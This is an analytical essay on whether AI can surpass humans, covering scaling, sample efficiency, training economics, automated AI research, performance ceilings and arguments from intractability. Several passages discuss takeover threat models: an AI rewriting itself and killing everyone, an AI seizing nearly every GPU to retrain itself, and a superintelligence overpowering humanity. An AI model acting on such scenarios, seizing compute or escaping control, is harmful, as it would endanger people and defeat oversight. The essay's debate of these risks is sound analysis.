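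The plateau that Dettmers thought he saw in Google's Gemini hasn't appeared in the year since his essay. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has begun to fall much faster. Scaling could still stall by December 2027, the later of his two deadlines. His doubts about physical work have held up better, since robots still do badly in ordinary homes.

Even if scaling stalls, that wouldn't rule out superintelligence. Diminishing returns make each improvement more expensive than the last, which is a good argument against an AI that improves itself without limit. But AI might still greatly surpass people before further improvements become unaffordable. Dettmers thinks human intelligence is at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough food to support a baby with a larger brain. That limit doesn't apply to data centres, whose owners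 can buy more electricity.

### A sudden leap on small hardware

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, uses the brain's efficiency to argue against only one scenario, put forward by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In it, an AI about as capable as a person rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more intelligent within days or hours, and kills everyone. Yudkowsky has argued that there is plenty of room for such a leap because the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that the brain is already close to the practical limit for conventional computers. If so, an AI couldn't become enormously more intelligent on the same hardware just by using energy better than a brain does. Cannell doesn't deny that AI could surpass people or be dangerous.

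Cannell also has an argument that doesn't depend on his physics, which the dispute over wires showed to be weak. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it took over every high-end GPU in the world. In 2023 there were fewer than a million, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOPs a day. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOPs, and that each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. At the upper estimate, the first level above human would take ten days. At the lower one, the AI might rise about three levels in a week.

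The stock of chips has grown a great deal since then, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s by early 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Together they could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs a day. Even at Cannell's upper estimate, an AI with all of them could reach the first level in less than a day and the second about a week later. But it would have to seize nearly every AI chip on Earth without anyone stopping it, and train efficiently across thousands of separate sites. Cannell considered this unlikely in 2023, when he thought only about a tenth of the world's GPUs were available to rent, and it is still unlikely.

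Cannell acknowledges that most of the uncertainty is about software. He doesn't expect a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude, because evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely and arrived at similar designs. Smaller savings clearly exist. Yang and Armour, for example, found a 27-fold difference in energy use between two configurations. An AI that found a saving of that size could run 27 times as many copies on the same power, a large gain but far less than the millionfold one that Cannell says Yudkowsky's scenario needs.

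A forum user called habryka replied to Cannell's first post that efficiency per joule matters little, because a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Habryka argued that even on Cannell's assumptions, the output of one power plant would probably be enough to overpower humanity. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brain's efficiency rules out superintelligence, since a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. It is a weaker answer to Cannell's claim about speed, because factories and power plants take years to build, and an AI that needs new ones can't become superintelligent in a few days. It could still do so over several years, or start in a data centre that people have already built for it.

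## Can AI surpass people while it learns from more data?

Companies can buy more electricity, even if power stations take years to build, but there may be too few examples of some skills for them to buy. The leading language models learn from more than 100,000 times as much language as a child hears. If that gap persists, AI might still surpass people by learning from more data than anyone could take in during a lifetime, or it might stop improving at skills for which data are scarce.

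### What the gap could mean

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the gap suggests that artificial general intelligence is far off. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Bouchard's main reason is that the world keeps changing, and a system that needs thousands of times as much practice as a person can't keep up. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then played against itself. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that this self-play amounted to about 13,300 years of game time. Bouchard thinks AlphaStar would be more likely than a professional to win a five-game match, but not a series of a hundred games over a month,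 because the professional would find its weaknesses and it couldn't adapt.

This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games with its parameters fixed, so a model can adapt to some changes without new training. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, although Bouchard had written that AI couldn't do research the way people do unless it could adapt from little data. The argument still applies to skills that are too large or too hard to describe to fit in a model's input. It also depends on which definition is used, because Bouchard counts learning from as little data as people do as part of general intelligence, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require it.

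Steven Byrnes also thinks current methods lack something important, but he expects that a much better algorithm exists and that it will run on modest hardware. He guesses that AI as capable and as fast as a person will need about "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training. He bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and treats the brain's sample efficiency as supporting evidence. He points out that no known general-purpose program could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of other experience.

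Carlsmith's estimates give an idea of how much computation a better algorithm could save. At 10^15 FLOPs per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs in its first 20 years, less than a hundredth of a 10^26-FLOP training run. At 10^17, the high end of Carlsmith's plausible range, it performs 6 × 10^25, more than half of such a run, and most of the saving disappears. Even at the lower rate, a gaming GPU that was only as fast as a brain would need 20 years to repeat this computation.

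Byrnes and Bouchard disagree mostly about how long it would take to find the missing algorithm. Byrnes notes that language models went from an obscure research topic in 2018 to passing graduate exams within seven years, and that a new method could spread faster now that the chips and software exist. Bouchard replies that nobody can predict the content of future science. The size of the gap can't settle this, because how much better a method is doesn't show how hard it is to find.

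*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that nothing so fundamental is missing. It attributes most of the gap to unequal comparisons, such as a teenager with 16 years of experience against a network that starts from nothing, and argues that developers can close most of the rest by using more computation on each training example. It cites, for example, Dreamer 4, a 2025 program that learned to predict what happens next in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, and then practised inside its own predictions. The program collected diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training. It also did much better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data.

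Similar methods work for text. Training a model four times on the same text improves it almost as much as training it once on four times as much new text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a program to write new documents related to the ones in a collection, then added its output to the training text. The resulting models improved by up to about 60% as much as they would have with 20 times as much original text.

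Byrnes objects that practice inside a model's own predictions is still practice. If a chess program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules but then played 40 million simulated ones, he would count those too, since a person who replays a game mentally also spends time on it. His objection matters for comparing brains with machines, but a company that is short of data and has plenty of chips can ignore it. The bigger weakness is that these experiments cut the need for real data by at most about a hundredfold, in a single game or in fairly small language models, while the gap in language is more than a thousand times larger than that.

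Patel accepts that the gap is real and that larger models won't close it, but he argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI companies can make money anyway. It would be absurd to train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer, because that person would be old by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on all that code at once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

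### Spreading the cost of training

Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill, including the experts who write examples. A person charges $50 to do the task once, and the model's computation costs $5, so each use saves $45. The training pays for itself after

$10,000,000 / $45 ≈ 222,000 uses

A better algorithm that needed one-hundredth of the data and cut the cost to $100,000 would lower the break-even point to about 2,200 uses, but the reduction would hardly matter for a common task.

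| Uses per year | Time to recover $10 million | Time to recover $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 222 years | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 | 22 years | 81 days |
| 1 million | 81 days | 19 hours |
| 100 million | 19 hours | 12 minutes |

For a rare task with only 1,000 uses a year, the company would never recover the $10 million. Rare tasks often share skills with common ones, so adding one may cost much less, but some jobs consist largely of problems nobody has seen before. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

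Tasks that change quickly are also a problem. Suppose a task stays the same for T months, and the company then needs d months and another $10 million to retrain the model. If the outdated model is useless in the meantime, the number of uses per month it needs to break even is

$10,000,000 / ($45 × (T − d))

If the task changes every six months and retraining takes two months, that is about 56,000 uses a month. If the task has changed again by the time retraining finishes, no number of uses is enough. A model that can learn the change from its input avoids this problem. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* therefore predicts that people will keep an advantage only where automation costs more than their wages and the task changes too fast for either retraining or in-context learning.

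In other fields, data are slow or costly to produce. Suppose the $10 million pays for 10,000 examples at $1,000 each. If each example were instead a laboratory experiment costing $50,000, the skill would cost $500 million and take 11 million uses to pay off. For a learner that needed 100 times fewer examples, the experiments would cost only $5 million. Time can be a harder limit than money. If each round of experiments takes six months and depends on the results of the last, 20 rounds take ten years however much a company spends. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

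Some rare skills might never earn back the cost of teaching them to AI, but a company that wanted superintelligence might accept that. Teaching 10,000 such skills at $10 million each would cost $100 billion, about a quarter of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital investments in 2025. On these numbers, rarity alone wouldn't stop AI from surpassing people. Fast-changing tasks and slow experiments are more serious obstacles, because a company can't buy data that don't exist yet.

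### How much a model learns from each attempt

Developers now teach models many skills by reinforcement learning, and the computation this takes depends on how much the model learns from each attempt. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that it learns very little. In pretraining, by contrast, the model is shown the correct next token after each prediction. With about 100,000 possible tokens, each answer provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well.

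In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it solved the problem. If its chance of success is p, the result gives it on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time, so reliability is especially hard to teach. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token of late pretraining. For an attempt of a million tokens, which Ord considers realistic for long software tasks, it is 3 million times less.

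The model also has to succeed sometimes to learn anything. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it will write about 10 billion tokens before its first success. Patel says this is why companies pay experts for so many worked examples, which raise the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

Ord acknowledges that some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or fail. He thinks the main drawback of reinforcement learning will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining on the whole web improved models at thousands of things their developers hadn't planned, while reinforcement learning makes them very good at the tasks they practise and helps less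 with others. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

Models have kept improving quickly in the year since Ord's essay, so a general slowdown hasn't been confirmed. Attempts have probably become longer in that time, which by his arithmetic should make each token less informative. Google raised the maximum output of Gemini 4 Argon from 64,000 tokens to a million, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes the company as saying the model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one go. Part of the reason for the continued improvement may be that pretraining, which Ord thought had nearly stopped growing, has picked up again. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called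 Gemini 4 the company's largest pretraining run so far. The loss of OpenAI's models has also fallen much faster since February.

Developers can also get around the limit of one bit per attempt. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student model writes, so the student gets feedback thousands of times per attempt. This works only if the teacher already has the skill.

Ord's prediction about breadth is harder to judge. Astra's success on private games suggests that skills carry over to new tasks, unless its training included many similar games. But *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models. By Reed's summary of the company's account, one engineer spends about a week building each practice environment to fix a single failure noticed in a leading model. If one fix improved many other skills, companies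 would need fewer environments.

### Can AI researchers solve the problem themselves?

Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find out how to learn from less data. These researchers could do this even if they needed far more data than people themselves, because they would only have to be good at AI research, which is full of quick experiments and clear scores. They would also have ready-made tests, since anyone can train a model on a small share of the data for a familiar task and see how well it does, as the BabyLM entrants do.

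Reed thinks automated research won't quickly produce superintelligence, because for most tasks the relevant data don't exist. Making a model 1,000 times more sample-efficient doesn't help if it has no examples at all. The web is full of advice about running companies and negotiating, but it has few records of each step people took while doing these things. Reed compares training on this advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is the work itself.

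Reed thinks simulated practice has similar limits. A simulator can't contain customers' preferences that nobody has observed, and researchers who never test a model on the real task can't tell whether it is improving. Even in programming, he notes, the maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one popular test's automatic grading. He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy.

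This is a good argument against superintelligence emerging from a sealed data centre within weeks, but a much weaker one against superintelligence in general, which Reed doesn't claim is impossible. People also lack data when they start a new job, and they learn by doing it. A model with human sample efficiency could do the same, and its maker could then copy what it learned to every other instance. Reed replies that researchers couldn't develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Researchers could start with the many fields where data already exist, but a method that works there might not work for negotiating a treaty.

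AI could also make data cheaper, even if it still needs just as much to learn. Agents can write practice problems and the programs that mark them, which would lower the cost of teaching a skill and the number of times the skill must be used to recover that cost. Agents can also reduce the need for real experiments. Playtech describes Dream-RSI, a Google DeepMind system that builds simulators from agents' past research attempts and can use them to test thousands of search strategies without repeating every expensive experiment.

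### Google's two accounts

Evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is mixed, even within one company. The review *Gemini 4 Argon* describes Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on the model, which included a new assessment of how far AI had automated the company's own research. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the assessment found that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and that the share of code changes staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% still needed human work, and people still chose the research directions and worked out why training runs went wrong.

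DeepMind found no statistically significant overall speed-up. Its index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, 30% faster than the 0.091 points a month before. But Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

At the end of November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI models were helping to build their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that the gains came largely from investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden change.

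Both statements may be true. The October report couldn't cover Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). A real speed-up can also fail to reach statistical significance if the data are too noisy. Google has reasons to present the evidence favourably in both settings, because a safety report looks better if the risk is low and investors want to hear about fast progress. The Next Web reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI.

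AI can also do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process much. If it makes a fraction f of the work k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If coding takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.37 times faster. Playtech reports that Google's AlphaEvolve agent made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened the training by only about 1%.

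OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs to research, the research process and the resulting improvements in models. The share of code that AI writes measures the process, whereas Kavukcuoglu's claim is about the improvements. Agents' performance within the process is also still uneven. By OpenAI's own figures, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

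To tell the two accounts apart, Google could train one model with its April methods and another with its November methods, using the same amount of computation for each. Any difference would come from better methods and data, not from more chips. Google could then trace which of those improvements its agents had found or built. A more direct test would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without the newest models, give the teams equal computing budgets, and compare their results. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the teams with the newest models should get clearly better results, and their lead should grow with each new model. If investment explains most of the gains, the lead should be small, and progress should slow when spending levels off.

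An outside investigation by METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. METR concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's internal models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't judge whether a shortage of data is one of them.

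## If no human advantage were left, would gains on every front be only a matter of time?

If no person could do any cognitive task with less energy, less data or fewer tries than a machine, there would be one less reason to expect a barrier to further gains. But this would show only that machines had caught up with people. The second inference, that gains on every front, up to superintelligence, would then be only a matter of time, needs several further assumptions.

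### The case for the inference

Brains prove that human abilities are physically possible, but not that anyone can build a machine with them. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of its water over the last ten minutes is possible, since it happened, but nobody could reproduce it. AI Impacts sees no sign that intelligence depends on that kind of precision, and points out that AI systems already do many human tasks.

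There is also reason to think people are nowhere near the top of the possible range of intelligence. Humans are the first species on Earth to build an advanced technological civilisation. If less intelligence had been enough, an earlier species would probably have built one, so people may have only slightly more than the minimum needed.

Machines can then be larger and faster than brains. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's summary of the advantages Bostrom listed in 2014. Signals travel along nerve fibres at some hundreds of metres per second, while light in an optical cable is about a million times faster. A computer can fill a warehouse, doesn't get tired and can transfer knowledge directly to another computer. A machine would not necessarily think a million times faster, because one thought may take it many more steps.

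The philosopher David Chalmers added a reason to expect the gains to continue. He argued in 2010 that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems (discussed in Thorstad, 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the 25th successor is almost 11 times as capable as the original (1.1^25 ≈ 10.8).

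### Tasks nobody has tested

The inference starts from the claim that people have no advantage on any cognitive task, but researchers can test only some tasks. Suppose they test 220, as many as Zeinali and colleagues used to measure AI agents, and find no human advantage on any of them. If people still have an advantage on a share q of all tasks, and the researchers chose theirs at random, the chance that they miss every such task is

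(1 − q)^220

For q = 1%, that is 11%. At the usual 95% confidence, the researchers could rule out only values of q above about 1.4%. If the world's jobs involve 20,000 distinct tasks, people could still be ahead on almost 300 of them.

In practice, researchers don't choose tasks at random. They prefer short tasks that are cheap to set up and easy to mark, which are also easier for developers to train AI on. Benchmarks rarely include tasks like calming a frightened patient or judging whether a business partner is honest. A perfect record on the tested tasks would therefore be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

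### Ceilings

Even if the first premise is true, it doesn't show how far performance can rise. On some tasks people are already at or near the limit. AI Impacts notes that people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that they already get most of the possible value out of choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine can do these things faster or more cheaply, but not much better.

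Other limits are well beyond anything people had reached. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, and the proof shows that the best possible method takes about n^2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that reduces the work from 10^12 operations to 10^9. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have reduced the work by another factor of ten, but the proof means that no such method exists for even a superintelligence to find.

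Unpredictability also limits performance. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements but couldn't remove this limit.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum of intelligence. There is now good evidence that they aren't, in at least some domains. Programs passed the best Go players years ago, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics (Gasarch, 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). Kelly also argues that intelligence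 can't be infinite because nothing physical is, but a superintelligence needs only to greatly exceed people, which a finite machine can do.

Ceilings therefore make it impossible to improve on every front, if each task counts as a front. They are much less of a problem for superintelligence, because Bostrom defines it by domains, not individual tasks. In medicine, people already do some tasks as well as possible, such as recording a patient's temperature, but there are many diseases that nobody can cure.

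### Are human minds already universal?

Some people think no mind can be superior to ours in kind. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a superintelligence could do only what people can do, though faster or more cheaply. It would have no advantage over us like the one we have over chimpanzees, which could never build rockets.

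The idea resembles a result in computer science. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, and so can a person with enough time and paper. Kelly points out that this equivalence holds only if we ignore time, and that no real computer has unlimited time or memory.

The time involved can be enormous. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters to produce one token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each. A person who took 30 seconds over each pair would need about 35,000 years of nonstop work to compute a single token by hand. Nobody would say that person is able to do the computation, even though it is possible in principle.

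Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and cost can be large enough to matter as much as differences in kind. A machine researcher that thought a thousand times faster than a person could do 40 years of thinking in about 15 days. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so such a machine could count as superintelligent even if people could eventually learn everything it understood.

Universality wouldn't protect human abilities either. If people can understand everything because their brains are universal computers, a machine that is also a universal computer could do the same with the right program. If this view is correct, it might limit what a superintelligence could be like, but it isn't a reason to think that nobody can build one.

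### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on one scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but we don't consider squirrels more intelligent than people.

CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that a machine can be more intelligent than a person by being better in every dimension, even if there is no single scale. It gives the example of baseball, where a centre fielder has to run, throw, hit and judge pitches. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is much better than the post's author at all of them. The post predicts that machines will pass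 people gradually, in one dimension after another.

This reply shows that Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow, but his point still matters for claims about every front. Suppose intelligence has 100 independent dimensions, and by some date a machine has a 99% chance of having passed people in each. The chance that it has passed them in all 100 is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The chance that it has passed them in at least 95 is about 99.9%. Since Bostrom's definition uses the phrase "virtually all", a system could be superintelligent long before it was ahead on every front.

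Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind can't do each task as well as a specialist. But trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A builder who can add memory, computing power and training can make a machine better at several things at once. The machine could also combine many specialised programs with one that sends each task to the right specialist. The harder cases are tasks that need several skills at the same time, such as negotiating while reading the other side's reactions.

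A machine can also be far superior overall without winning on every front, as aircraft show. Olin-Ammentorp points out that only aircraft can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but that until drones arrived, they couldn't replace carrier pigeons for delivering one small parcel. Birds still have other advantages, such as landing on a twig, finding their own food and reproducing, but aircraft transformed travel and war anyway.

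The comparison has limits. Aircraft outperform birds in some kinds of flight but not in virtually all of them, so they wouldn't count as "superflight" by a standard as strict as Bostrom's. Humans could therefore keep a few advantages over a superintelligence only if those advantages affected few of the domains that people care about.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

A much more radical objection is that machines can't learn to think like people in any realistic amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present this as a mathematical theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). If they were right, AI could never reach general parity by learning from data, and the second inference would lack its premise.

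They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer has to find a program A, no larger than the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, and n is the length of its description. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 2% of the time would be good enough. The engineer's method also needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

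The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Anyone with a fast way of doing Dr. Ingenia's task could use it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true. So Dr. Ingenia's task must be hard too.

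Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this argument. The proof requires a method that can learn from almost any data a fast program could generate, including data unrelated to people, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, almost always follow the rules.

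Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning would also prove that no machine can learn to recognise the photos in ImageNet, which networks have done well since 2012. It would even prove that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A method doesn't have to suit all possible data. Image-recognition networks learn easily from photos because their filters suit the structure of photos.

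Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out arbitrary procedures, including encryption, whose results can't be learned from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and would use pen and paper for most such procedures. If the data included the written steps, learning might become much easier. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that machines can't learn human cognition, not that he has proved they can.

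Guerzhoy's criticism is convincing, and language models give another reason for doubt. Writing is a human behaviour, and these models predict the next word of a text better than people do, and far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would probably call them "decoys", their word for systems that seem human-like only until they are rigorously tested. Models do make different mistakes from people. But a superintelligence has to outperform people and doesn't have to behave like them, so even a valid proof about human-like behaviour wouldn't rule it out.

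### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Arguments from intractability also depend on how hard the hard problems are, and in October 2026 computer scientists had to give up one of their main assumptions about that. The assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names up to three variables and a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has its named value. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. Under ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so the number of steps grows exponentially with n whatever the method.

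OpenAI's AI found a method that does. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives its running time as roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant, times a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent still increases with n, but in the long run it falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH had ruled out.

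The improvement is tiny at realistic sizes. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the formula would stay below 2^n only for puzzles with more than 65,536 variables, and the exponent would fall to half of n only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to the difficulty of useful cases, since good software already solves many real cases of NP-complete problems such as this one (Computational Complexity, *AI and Intro Theory*, 2025).

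The refutation matters more for theory. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems take exponential time, such as finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to one another. Those arguments no longer work, although the problems may still be hard for other reasons. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Ramamohan Paturi, who introduced ETH with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised but thinks the research built around it won't disappear. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

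The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That would require a polynomial-time method, with a running time such as n² or n³. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that the new method takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. P versus NP was still open at the start of December.

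Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem rests on NP-hardness, so the disproof of ETH doesn't refute it, but it does weaken their claim that human-like AI would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. If P and NP differ, no method for an NP-hard problem runs in polynomial time, but the best method might still be fast enough to use. For n = 1,000, a running time of 2^n is about 10^301 steps, while 2^√n is only about 3 billion, although neither is polynomial. ETH was the standard reason to expect running times closer to 2^n.

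The episode also shows why we should trust conjectured limits less than proved ones. Most computer scientists treated ETH as true, and it was false. Many also expected a faster method of matrix multiplication than is possible. What experts find plausible is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that AI will or won't hit a ceiling.

### How quickly can a learner find out that it is wrong?

According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company finished checking it by computer the next day. Few fields outside mathematics allow such quick feedback. People still have to make sure that the computer checked the theorem they meant, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, but they don't have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

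In medicine, by contrast, suppose half of patients survive for five years with an existing drug and 55% with a new one. A standard rule for the number of patients each group needs, if researchers are to have a good chance of detecting the difference, is

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the survival rate and d is the difference. This gives 1,600 patients in each group, and the researchers have to wait five years for the result. A more intelligent scientist might choose a drug that raises survival to 60%, which cuts the number to 400 per group, but the wait is still five years. In politics, a country can't rerun an election or a decade of economic policy to see what would have happened otherwise.

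Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out.

People face these delays too, so matching human efficiency wouldn't remove them, and they don't prevent a machine from surpassing people. It only has to choose better experiments or learn more from each one, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in AI research. Slow feedback limits how quickly a superintelligence could cure diseases or reform governments more than it limits whether a machine could become better than people at either.

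### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating pace until it is many times more intelligent than people. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for it, though he doesn't argue that it is physically impossible.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of 18, so they had to spend far more on research.

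Thorstad considers Chalmers's evidence for proportional gains too weak to outweigh this. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

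But diminishing returns don't necessarily slow progress if the researchers improve too. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If the AI does the research, each doubling may also make the researchers more productive. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold gain, would take.

| Effect of each doubling on the researchers | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
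|---|---|---|
| 3 times as productive | A third less | 2.9 years |
| 2 times as productive | The same | 10 years |
| 1.5 times as productive | A third more | 50 years |
| No more productive | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

In the top row, the gains speed up so much that an unlimited number of doublings would take only three years. Bostrom's 2014 model, as Thorstad describes it, also reaches infinity in a finite time, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. No real process does that, because something else runs out first. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population, now about 8 billion, would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had.

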